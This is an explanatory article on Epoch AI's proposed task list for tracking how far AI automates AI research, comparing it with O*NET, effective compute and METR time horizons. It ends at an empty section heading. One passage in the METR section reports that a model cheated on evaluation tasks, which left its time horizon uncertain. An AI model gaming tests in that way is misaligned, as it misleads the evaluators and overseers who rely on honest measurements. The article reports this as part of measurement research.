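# Epoch AI's proposed O*NET for AI research: a task list for tracking automation

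## What is O*NET, and what would it mean to automate AI research?

The "O*NET for AI R&D" is a proposed list of the tasks that make up AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of creating better AI systems. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published it in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, a post of 17 June 2026 in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The list covers the work of a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models of its time. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, with each task rated from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The authors based the list on earlier literature and brainstorming. They call it their "best first attempt" and ask readers to point out tasks that are missing or wrongly described. The newsletter version carries a notice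 that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily Epoch AI's.

### The O*NET database

Epoch AI modeled its list on the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, a free public database of the work Americans do. The US Department of Labor sponsors O*NET through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. According to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*, the database has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data, and these represent more than 55,000 separate jobs.

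Each occupation has its own task statements, single sentences that each describe one piece of the work, such as "Conduct exercise electrocardiogram tests to monitor cardiovascular activity under stress". The National Center for O*NET Development's *O*NET Data Dictionary 30.2* (2026) puts the total at 18,796. For most occupations, people who hold the job rate whether each task is relevant to their work, how important it is on a five-point scale, and how often they do it, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". In one sample entry, about sixty workers in a transport occupation rated a task that all of them found relevant and 83% did daily, and its mean importance was 4.84. A task is core to an occupation if its relevance reaches 67% and its mean importance reaches 3.0, and supplemental otherwise.

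Task statements written for one occupation are hard to compare with those written for another, so O*NET also links them to a shared hierarchy of work activities, with more than 2,000 detailed activities at the bottom and 41 general ones at the top. O*NET lists skills separately. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output and a skill as a worker's capability. Analysts, rather than job holders, score each skill in O*NET, such as reading comprehension, on its importance to the occupation and the level the work requires.

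O*NET OnLine's closest entry to AI researcher is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, an occupation with about 40,300 employees in 2024. The entry lists fifteen tasks, including "design computers and the software that runs them" and preparing and monitoring budgets. Complex problem solving and critical thinking top its list of skills, and programming is seventh. Denain, Kwon and Ho found tasks at this level too broad for tracking AI research, so they wrote their own.

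Each quarterly update to O*NET changes only part of the database. The publication schedule in O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows that surveys of job holders and occupational experts refreshed between 80 and 126 occupations a year from 2007 to 2024. At that pace, covering all of the roughly 900 occupations takes about nine years. The August 2026 release was about twice the usual size. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new survey data for 208 occupations, including new task ratings for 205 of them. Between surveys, the programme's staff also use job postings, machine learning and, since December 2025, a method that combines AI with expert judgement. For work that changes quickly, O*NET keeps a file of "emerging tasks", which contained 328 tasks in February 2026. Analysts propose these tasks for future surveys based on workers' comments, research into new technology and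 advice from professional bodies.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most research on AI and employment uses this database. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review for the O*NET programme, found that sixteen of nineteen core studies used O*NET data. The studies used it because economists now treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which technology takes over one at a time.

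*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) is an influential statement of the idea. It takes a "machine's-eye" view of work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object or performing a calculation, and concludes that computers can do the tasks that follow explicit rules. The paper argues that as computing power became cheaper, employers would buy computers for those tasks and want more human labour for the rest, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading people. One of its examples is the cash machine, which took over many of a bank teller's functions although it could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. A machine can therefore replace part of a job without doing that part the way a person did.

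When they tested the model on American data from 1960 to 1998, almost half of the effect they found on demand for college-educated workers came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which a count of job titles would have missed. Their boundary between what computers could and could not do is now out of date. They listed reading scrawled handwriting as something computers could not do, but machine learning has since removed the need for a programmer to write down the rules. Economists still analyze work task by task.

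Treating a job as a bundle of tasks simplifies it in at least two ways. First, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, stress that technology also creates new tasks for people, so any fixed list goes out of date. Second, whether to automate a task can depend on the tasks around it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI drafts the report, a person has to check the draft. If AI also builds the analysis, the person still makes only one check, but the final report is more likely to be wrong. An employer may therefore hand over the analysis even if a human would be the better choice for that step alone.

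Their evidence fits this account, since AI is more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it also does the adjacent steps. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to generate one, but they found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had put in sequence. If AI research works the same way, AI will tend to take over its tasks in clusters, and a score that has barely changed for a year could jump.

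### One experiment from idea to decision

A frontier AI company's main product is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts these weights, using vast amounts of text and many practice problems, until the outputs are good. Much of the research is a search for ways to train a better model with the same computing power.

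One such change is publicly documented in the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. In October 2024, contributors introduced Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting a model's weights based on its errors. Training time fell 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*.

Suppose a researcher at a frontier company had the same idea. The researcher first suspects that the usual adjustments change the weights too much in a few directions, and that evening them out would speed up learning. They then decide what to compare the new optimizer with and how large a gain would be worth having.

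Next, somebody has to write the optimizer's code, fit it into training software that spreads one model over many chips, and check that it computes what it should. Researchers then book chips and train two small models that differ only in the optimizer. While the models train, people watch the loss, a running measure of prediction error. Chips fail and the loss sometimes jumps for no obvious reason, and whoever is on duty must decide whether to restart the run, go back to an earlier save or give up.

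Once the results are in, the researcher checks whether the gain is real. The old optimizer may have had poor settings, or the new one may have had a lucky start. A gain can also disappear in larger models, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison on them. The last step is deciding whether to use the new optimizer in the company's next big training run. Other proposals compete for a place in that run, which can occupy a large share of the company's chips for weeks or months, so a mistake at this point costs far more than one in the small test.

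Much of AI research is software engineering, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* emphasises. Deciding what to try and which results to trust is harder to classify. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, and they thought engineering tasks would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

### Capability, use and autonomy

People who say that AI has "automated" a step of that experiment may mean that an AI system can do it, that researchers use AI for it, or that AI does it without supervision. People often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another.

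Tests and demonstrations show capability. In January 2026, TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem, produced a new version of a low-level chip program used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. This version beat the best human ones by more than 15%, and expert engineers who had set the problem called the result "legit". This shows that AI can write excellent code of that kind, but it doesn't show how many engineers have stopped writing it themselves.

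To measure how AI is used, one has to look at what people do at work. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes staff at frontier companies who now code entirely through AI systems and increasingly have those systems write the tests and check the code too. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is well placed to know but also has a stake in the story. In his account, AI speeds up the people who do the research but has not replaced them.

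Autonomy depends on whether a person checks the result. Demirer and colleagues call a step "augmented" if a human verifies the AI's output and "automated" if the output goes straight to the next step. In one version of their data scientist example, AI fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report, and the human reads only the report. AI is used in three of the job's five steps, but only fetching the data and building the analysis count as automated.

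Unsupervised work in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that during MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI rebuilds existing programs without seeing their source code, one run lasted 19 days without human intervention. But the original program defines the correct behaviour in that benchmark, and a new optimizer has no original to match. A company that lets AI test a new optimizer without checking the work risks an error ending up in its next model.

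Employers may not use an AI system even for tasks it can do, because checking its work can take as long as doing the work. Putka and colleagues find that most research on AI and jobs either examines what AI could do or tracks how people use it, by matching records of real conversations with systems such as Claude to O*NET's task statements. Denain, Kwon and Ho's scale runs from "not used" to "autonomous", so a single rating combines how much people use AI with how little they supervise it.

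### Full automation and the intelligence explosion

Forecasters are especially interested in the top of that scale because AI research produces better AI. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Jang, *Underdetermination at the frontier*). Skilled people now do much of the research, and there are only so many of them. If a model could do all of it, a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Those copies would build a better model, which would be better still at research. An intelligence explosion is the rapid speed-up of AI progress that might follow.

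The idea that automating AI research would speed up AI progress remains a hypothesis. In a post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill imagine a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, and ask how much faster AI would then improve. They judge that the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* also raises a concern about control, because automated research would be harder for humans to understand and companies would have a strong incentive to remove humans from the process to get there first.

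*Full* automation matters so much because of bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of the whole process however fast the others become. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes this effect. Suppose AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and people do the other half at their old pace. The whole job then takes 50.5% of the time it used to, so it is not quite twice as fast. It becomes a hundred times faster only if AI speeds up the human half by the same amount and nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, holds the work up.

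Doubling the pace would still be a large change, and it would happen while humans were still doing half the work. Denain, Kwon and Ho note in a footnote that an intelligence explosion, depending on how one defines it, could start well before full automation. AI would probably give researchers substantial uplift first, where uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Forecasters who watch only for full automation could therefore miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

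The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 disagreed substantially about when AI would take over all of their tasks. On 9 October 2026, Owen and Lynette Bye published a post for Epoch AI titled "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", with a subtitle that began "Not yet".

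## Why did the authors find existing measures inadequate?

Most forecasters of AI progress take a quantity that has grown steadily for years and extend the trend until it reaches a level at which they think AI could do AI research. Denain, Kwon and Ho accept that this works well enough to be a state-of-the-art approach, but they object to the quantities forecasters use. Full automation of AI research has been so hard to measure that forecasters plot what they can measure instead. The authors call this "streetlighting", after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, though he dropped them elsewhere.

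A proxy can diverge from what it is meant to measure. Even a proxy that tracks its target closely can be hard to interpret, because someone has to decide which value means "AI can now do the research".

### Effective compute

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, known as its compute. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, so a bare count of operations understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this:

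effective compute = operations used in training × efficiency of the methods

The efficiency term is the factor by which better methods have cut the operations needed for a given performance since a reference date. If a company trains a model with ten times as many operations as its last one, using methods three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

The best-known extrapolation appeared in "Situational Awareness", an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He estimated that larger training runs and better methods were each adding about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, for a combined tenfold annual increase. He extended the curve several years ahead and marked it with human equivalents: a preschooler for GPT-2, a smart high-school student for GPT-4, and an automated AI researcher or engineer further up.

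Both terms of the comparison in this forecast depend on judgement. Researchers estimate the efficiency factor by comparing old and new methods on some test, and a different test can give a different answer. Deciding where to put the automated researcher on the curve takes even more guesswork. The data on compute don't show how much compute it would take to match the world's best AI researchers, and Denain, Kwon and Ho write that forecasters have to settle the point on "vibes". The comparisons to school ages don't help much, because GPT-4 knew more law and chemistry than any high-school student but was far worse at finishing a long project.

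If effective compute grows tenfold a year, two forecasters who agree on all the past data but whose guesses of the amount required differ by a factor of a thousand will predict dates three years apart. Effective compute is also an input, so it would rise just as fast at a company whose researchers had handed none of their work to AI.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, concerns what models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time.

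The tasks come from three collections, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. SWAA consists of small jobs in ordinary computer software, HCAST of harder software engineering problems, and RE-Bench of research engineering in machine learning. METR first had skilled people do the tasks against the clock. According to a review of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, these people earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

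probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half whatever β is. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks and two-thirds of one-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of half an hour or less.

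The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. It grew 1,500-fold in six years, doubling about every seven months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used this trend to forecast when AI systems would become "superhuman coders", able to do the coding in AI research better and faster than the best human engineers. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive before the rest of AI research is automated.

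As with effective compute, the forecaster has to choose a threshold. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours. It needs between six and seven doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, and ten to reach a working year of 2,000. At seven months per doubling, it would reach a working month in less than four years and a working year in nearly six. The growth rate is also uncertain. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If growth stayed at tenfold a year, the model would reach a working year in three years.

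Denain, Kwon and Ho are more concerned with what the tasks leave out. They write that being able to fine-tune a small GPT-2 model is different from being able to coordinate five projects at once, in a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. In the optimizer experiment, writing the code is the kind of task METR can set. Deciding whether the optimizer belongs in the company's next big training run is not, because no program can score the answer. The time a human takes would also be a poor guide to the difficulty of that decision, since a research lead might make it in ten minutes by drawing on ten years' experience.

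Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. It says people overextend the result by sharing a graph about software engineering as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of all knowledge workers.

METR also began to run short of long tasks in 2026. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take humans sixteen hours or more, and that METR described one model's result as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". With so few long tasks, a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate substantially.

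Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026 METR said it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If horizons double every seven months, the lowest and highest figures are more than two and a half years of progress apart.

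In December 2026, METR's website features a study on how the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly while becoming harder to measure. It also features an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. Time horizon estimates have become least certain at the task lengths that matter most to forecasts like *AI 2027*.

### The closest job in O*NET

METR's tasks cover only part of an AI researcher's job. O*NET is supposed to describe whole jobs, but the fifteen tasks in O*NET OnLine's entry for Computer and Information Research Scientists read more like the duties of someone who runs a computing department. Six are management tasks: assigning work, setting goals and policies, developing performance standards, directing departments, making staffing decisions and looking after budgets. Another is maintaining the network. One names fields of research,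 but they are virtual reality, human-computer interaction and robotics.

No task in O*NET's list mentions experiments or datasets, and the only mention of training is about training subordinates. Further down the page, O*NET does include PyTorch, the software library most AI researchers use to build their models, but classifies it as database query software.

The first task is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Denain, Kwon and Ho ask which problems and solutions it means, and what would not count as "involving" software when nearly everything an AI engineer does involves it. In the optimizer experiment, the task would cover the original hunch about lopsided adjustments, writing the code, investigating why the loss jumped, and checking whether the gain was luck.

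AI might do almost all of the coding but contribute little to the hunch. A rater thinking of the code could reasonably score the task 4 out of 5 for automation, while one thinking of the hunch could give it a 1. If AI then became good at diagnosing failed training runs, neither rater would have much reason to change their score. Ratings collected over the years would mostly reflect which part of the task the raters had in mind.

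The authors don't blame O*NET for this, because its designers set out to map the whole US economy before large language models existed and would not have given a few thousand people at frontier companies their own entry. Some of its statements are precise enough to rate. For example, a hospital could say how much of the work of conducting exercise electrocardiogram tests AI does, because that is a single activity.

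Researchers who study AI in ordinary jobs have had the same difficulty, though. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) describes isolated O*NET task descriptions as "often semantically underspecified" and adds news articles and academic papers as context before scoring the tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) also draws on news and academic papers, and warns that a task that sounds suitable for AI may in practice require physical access, a real-time response or somebody to take responsibility for the outcome.

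### What O*NET has been good for

Vague tasks do less harm when a study covers the whole economy, because errors on individual tasks can partly cancel out. In exposure studies, for example, researchers judge which O*NET tasks AI could affect and add up the results by occupation. Stanford SALT Lab cites one such estimate, which found that large language models may affect at least 10% of tasks for around 80% of American workers, and could affect more than half of tasks for 19%.

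Benchmark designers use O*NET to decide what to test. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, combined O*NET's task statements with employment data to find economically important knowledge-work tasks. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) points out that GDPval left out construction and any task involving physical movement. By the paper's count, 137 of the 169 O*NET tasks for seven construction occupations involve such movement.

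Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applied the same exercise to 29 AI benchmarks at once and found that they covered 924 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark prompts. The benchmarks reached 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor could measure this streetlighting across the whole economy because O*NET also lists the tasks that nobody had tested. Denain, Kwon and Ho want to do the same for AI research.

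O*NET has also given surveys of AI use a common set of activities to ask about. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about the tasks they use AI for. Equitable Growth's summary of the paper describes the results as the first nationally representative figures on AI use in such detail. The survey found that workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but that in most of these fewer than half of workers use it. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in use but left much of it unexplained, so a forecaster cannot predict adoption only from a judgement of what AI could do.

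Bick and colleagues also found that studies sorting chatbot conversations into O*NET's activities tend to put too many of them into generic activities that many occupations share. The same could easily happen at a frontier company that sorted its researchers' AI use by O*NET task, since most of it would fall under "analyze problems."

### What worker interviews added

TaskNet, a Stanford project that builds task lists from interviews with workers, also provides evidence of gaps in O*NET. Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) first released the results in a working paper, *TaskNet*, on 26 October. They are independent of Denain, Kwon and Ho, but one of the six, Phil Lewis, works at the National Center for O*NET Development, which if anything makes their criticism more credible.

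The team interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and collected 2,726 reports of what they did at work. Software standardised the reports and combined them into 202 task statements, which analysts at the O*NET Center accepted. Nordqvist (2026) cautions in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that this acceptance does not mean O*NET has added the statements to its database. A separate group of 318 workers then rated the statements for relevance and importance.

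Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports that O*NET had 118 tasks for the six occupations and that TaskNet matched 75% of them. The interviews therefore missed about thirty of O*NET's tasks, so they aren't a complete record of the work either.

The team tested the new list against reports from workers whose interviews were not used to build it. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks those workers reported, compared with 79% for O*NET. The difference was much smaller for job postings, where TaskNet matched 72.5% of the activities employers listed and O*NET matched 70.2%. Job postings and O*NET may well omit some of the same tasks, since both summarize a job, while workers who talk through their days mention things that summaries leave out.

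Mercor attributed five of the new or changed tasks to AI. These include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material.

When the team recalculated AI exposure with the longer lists, some estimates rose and others fell. Adding tasks can change an occupation's exposure even if AI's abilities stay the same. The six occupations have about 20 O*NET tasks each, and TaskNet added about 13 more to each. Suppose AI could affect 10 of an occupation's original 20 tasks, which makes its exposure 50%. If AI could also affect 10 of the 13 new tasks, exposure would rise to 61%. If it could affect only 3 of them, exposure would fall to 39%.

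The same arithmetic applies to any count of automated tasks in AI research. If a company reported that AI had automated half of its research tasks, the figure might depend as much on which tasks were listed as on what the AI could do. TaskNet covers only six occupations, and its results don't show how large the gaps would be for AI research. But they do suggest asking the people who do the work what their tasks are. Denain, Kwon and Ho instead started from earlier literature and their own ideas.

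### The case for the proxies

Effective compute and the time horizon have advantages that a list of rated tasks lacks. METR can give the same tasks to a model from 2019 and a model from 2025 and compare the results, and anyone with access to the tasks and models can repeat the test. Denain, Kwon and Ho based their ratings on their own judgement in June 2026 and had no earlier ratings from which to plot a trend.

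The time horizon has also passed at least one modest test as a forecasting tool. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of nearly two hours. At one doubling every seven months, the leading models would have reached almost four hours by November. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, slightly exceeded this with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the METR paper's authors.

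Forecasters still rely on METR's measure because of that record. Transformer reports that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". This suggests limited confidence in benchmarks in general, but critics of the measure would still need to name a better one. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that the International AI Safety Report uses the chart as a key reference, and that one of its authors has answered the criticisms of its method.

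Denain, Kwon and Ho hope their task list will provide an additional signal alongside benchmarks and time horizons, not replace them. They write that even with a perfect list, someone would still have to measure how well AI performs each task. The list's first use would be to help interpret the existing graphs. If scores on RE-Bench rise, a forecaster could use the list to see which research tasks resemble those in the test, such as writing and debugging experiment code, and which the test doesn't cover, such as choosing the experiment.

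## What tasks are on the list, and how was it drawn up?

Denain, Kwon and Ho divided their list into six categories of work, each with several subcategories that contain the tasks. A companion document, which they call "the main artifact of this work", describes the tasks and gives concrete examples. The newsletter post covers one category in some detail and mentions only a few tasks from the other five.

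Each category and subcategory also has inputs, which people need before they start the work, and outputs, which they have when they finish. In the Run category, for example, the input could be a benchmark along with its infrastructure and scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and the output could be a set of final results. These boundaries, which O*NET's "Analyze problems to develop solutions" lacks, help a rater tell neighbouring kinds of work apart. Writing the benchmark comes before Run, and interpreting the scores comes after it.

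### The six categories

The categories correspond to parts of the AI research cycle. Envisioning's glossary entry *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists them as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Going by those names, the optimizer experiment would involve all six.

Under Decide, the researcher judges whether the hunch about lopsided adjustments deserves time and chips when there are other ideas to test. Denain, Kwon and Ho mention "deciding what experiment to run next" when they discuss how to sort records of AI use, and that activity probably belongs here. Design would cover planning a fair test.

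Build is the engineering work of writing the optimizer's code and fitting it into the company's training software. It matches another of the authors' examples, "writing experiment code". Run covers training the two models and keeping the chips working while they train. In Analyze, the researcher finds out whether the gain is real.

Communicate would include telling colleagues about the result. One task the authors quote is to "write a memo summarizing key takeaways", and here the memo might go to the people planning the next big training run. They would then decide whether to use the optimizer, and that decision starts the cycle again.

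Real projects don't always follow this order. A researcher who finds a strange result in Analyze might go back to Build to look for a bug, then repeat Run. The categories group tasks by kind of work, so one person may do tasks from four of them in an afternoon.

### Keeping experiments and services running

The fourth category, Run, has three subcategories and covers tasks such as executing training runs and deploying AI systems to the public.

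Subcategory 4.1, monitoring runs, covers watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and returning the run to a healthy state. It applies to ordinary training, tests of a model and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. When the loss jumps in the optimizer experiment, the person on duty has to work out whether a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or the optimizer itself caused it, because each needs a different fix. One of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 called this "babysitting training runs" and singled it out as very labour-intensive.

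Hardware infrastructure operations (4.2) is the work of keeping clusters, the large groups of linked chips on which models train, "healthy, well-utilized, and quickly recoverable". If every chip works but half of them are waiting for a job, the cluster is healthy but poorly utilized. Scheduling can be quite manual. Another of Owen's interviewees spent part of the working day filling in a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when they were supposed to run.

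The third subcategory, 4.3, is inference reliability engineering. Inference means using a trained model to produce answers. Engineers keep the service that customers use stable and fast, and restore it quickly when it fails. They might do this when demand surges or an update slows the model down.

Whether 4.3 belongs on a list of research tasks is debatable. The authors set out to cover the work of a frontier AI company, which includes serving its models, and researchers who write their code through an AI system depend on that system staying up. But the authors' example of an output for Run, a "set of final results", fits a test much better than a live service, which has no final results. And if AI took over keeping a chatbot online, the ratings for Run would rise even if nobody did research any differently. A forecaster interested in an intelligence explosion should probably look at 4.3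 separately from the other two.

Still, the three descriptions are specific enough to rate. An engineer at a frontier company could say how much of the monitoring was done by AI last month, and an engineer at a rival company would understand the answer.

### Where to divide one task from another

Denain, Kwon and Ho used a literature review and brainstorming to make a long list of the tasks that AI research currently involves. They then grouped the tasks into the six categories, which they say were inspired by earlier work. Envisioning also lists interviews with AI researchers as a source, but Denain, Kwon and Ho don't mention conducting any. Their biographies under the post don't mention time at a frontier AI company, although Kwon worked on multilingual language models at LG AI Research. AI researchers can report mistakes through the list's feedback form.

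Epoch AI split a task into smaller ones if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Suppose the list had a single task called "handle a failed training run". AI might soon be able to spot the failure and restart the run, but take years longer to learn to judge when a run is no longer worth saving. A single rating would have to average the two abilities, so it would barely change when AI mastered the first, whereas separate ratings would show the progress.

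The rule is partly circular, because to apply it the authors had to guess which parts of research AI would take over first, and the list is supposed to help forecasters answer that question. If they wrongly expected AI to take over two activities at the same time, they would have left them as one task, and its single rating would hide the difference. Raters should notice such mistakes over time, when they want to give one task two scores. The authors could then split the task, but to compare the halves with the original list, they would also have to rate them as of June 2026.

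The list divides the work more finely where it requires "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are promising and which results to trust, because people seem to disagree about such tasks. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, a method for improving a model after its initial training.

More detail should make those disagreements easier to settle. When two people argue about whether AI has research taste, one may mean choosing a research topic and the other predicting from a small experiment what will happen at scale. If the list separates these tasks, they can rate each one and see where they disagree. But splitting taste into more tasks also gives it more weight in any simple count, just as the tasks TaskNet added changed estimates of AI exposure. A company could look less automated only because the list has many entries for the work that is hardest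 for AI.

The authors acknowledge that other levels of detail are possible, and Anthropic has since used a much finer one. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, of which 378 are at the most specific level, about six times as many as on the June list. Because Anthropic started from records of work that people and AI systems had done, it is less likely to have overlooked routine tasks. Outsiders can't build a list this way because they don't have access to the records.

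### Why not follow the stages of training?

The authors considered a more obvious layout, with one category for each stage of making a model. Companies usually describe these stages as pre-training, post-training and inference. In pre-training, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In post-training, further examples and reinforcement learning make it more useful and better at solving problems. Inference happens when people use the model.

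Denain, Kwon and Ho rejected this for two reasons. Many tasks would appear more than once, since people write experiment code for pre-training, post-training and inference. In the optimizer experiment, the same code might be used in both pre-training and post-training, and a rater would have to choose one stage or count the code twice. Some tasks also wouldn't fit any stage, partly because real training is much messier than a division into three stages.

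One argument for the rejected layout is that AI may be better at writing code for post-training experiments, which can be small, than for a pre-training run spread over a huge cluster. A single task called "writing code for experiments" would hide that difference. The authors' rule is that they should split a task if AI will automate its parts at very different times, so the stages could return as subdivisions of individual tasks. Inference is already listed separately, as 4.3. The authors leave the question open and say that their decision doesn't mean the other layout is unworkable.

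### What AI researchers described in 2024

Epoch AI had asked researchers about their work before. In August 2024, Owen published hour-long interviews with eight of them, funded by the UK AI Safety Institute. Each interview began with the participant's daily work and how much of it AI might automate within five years. Owen then showed participants two tests under development for AI systems and asked how much of their time a system that could pass the tests would save. Denain, Kwon and Ho thank Owen for feedback on their own list.

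He invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their publications, existing contacts and referrals. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two on open-source projects and one at a start-up, and two were graduate students. Half had helped to develop large language models. Because the group was small and chosen partly through acquaintance, it is weak evidence of how common each opinion was, though it can show what kinds of work exist and why researchers disagree.

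The participants described research as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. Owen divided the loop into four stages and eight kinds of work, and summarised how easy each looked to automate.

| Stage | Kind of work | Outlook for automation in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning, such as choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning, such as deciding which experiments come first | Unclear |
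| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering, such as writing a first working version | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering, such as making code use less memory | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organising distributed training, such as allocating chips | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Easier |
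| Analyzing results | Interpreting results and finding causes | Harder |

Two other activities, communication and studying other people's work, came up repeatedly but were not part of the loop. Most of the communication was informal, and participants often treated papers and documentation as an afterthought.

Planning and choosing hypotheses are the hardest tasks to automate. Six participants stressed how much depends on them, but their descriptions suggest that these tasks take relatively few hours. One pointed out that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project suffers. Engineering and debugging took far more time. The same participant estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails.

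All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on engineering, but they disagreed about the pace. Two thought AI agents would be able to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions within that time, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two were pessimistic, and one of them considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Clark's account of frontier companies in 2026 suggests that automation, at least in coding, has moved faster than most of the group predicted.

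Some of the participants' doubts concern the idea of dividing research into tasks. One said that when you do something for the first time, writing the code yourself teaches you which decisions went into it, which you need to know when something goes wrong later. If that is right, a company that hands Build to AI may make Analyze harder for the humans who still do it. Another participant asked what to conclude when an AI agent tries a method and reports failure, since the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. Neither problem has an obvious place in a list where each task is rated separately.

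The 2026 list is much more detailed than Owen's eight kinds of work. It also gives building its own category, whereas Owen put coding under the design of experiments. The Run category is probably the largest improvement. Only two of Owen's participants distinguished organising runs from monitoring them, and those who worked on small experiments hardly mentioned running them as a separate job. None of his categories covers serving a model to customers. These are large omissions for a company that trains on enormous clusters.

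Unlike the 0-to-5 ratings, the interviews give a sense of how much time each kind of work takes and how important it is. Seven of the eight participants mentioned studying other people's work. None of the six category names suggests this activity, although reading could be part of deciding what to do.

### Overlaps, obsolete tasks and new ones

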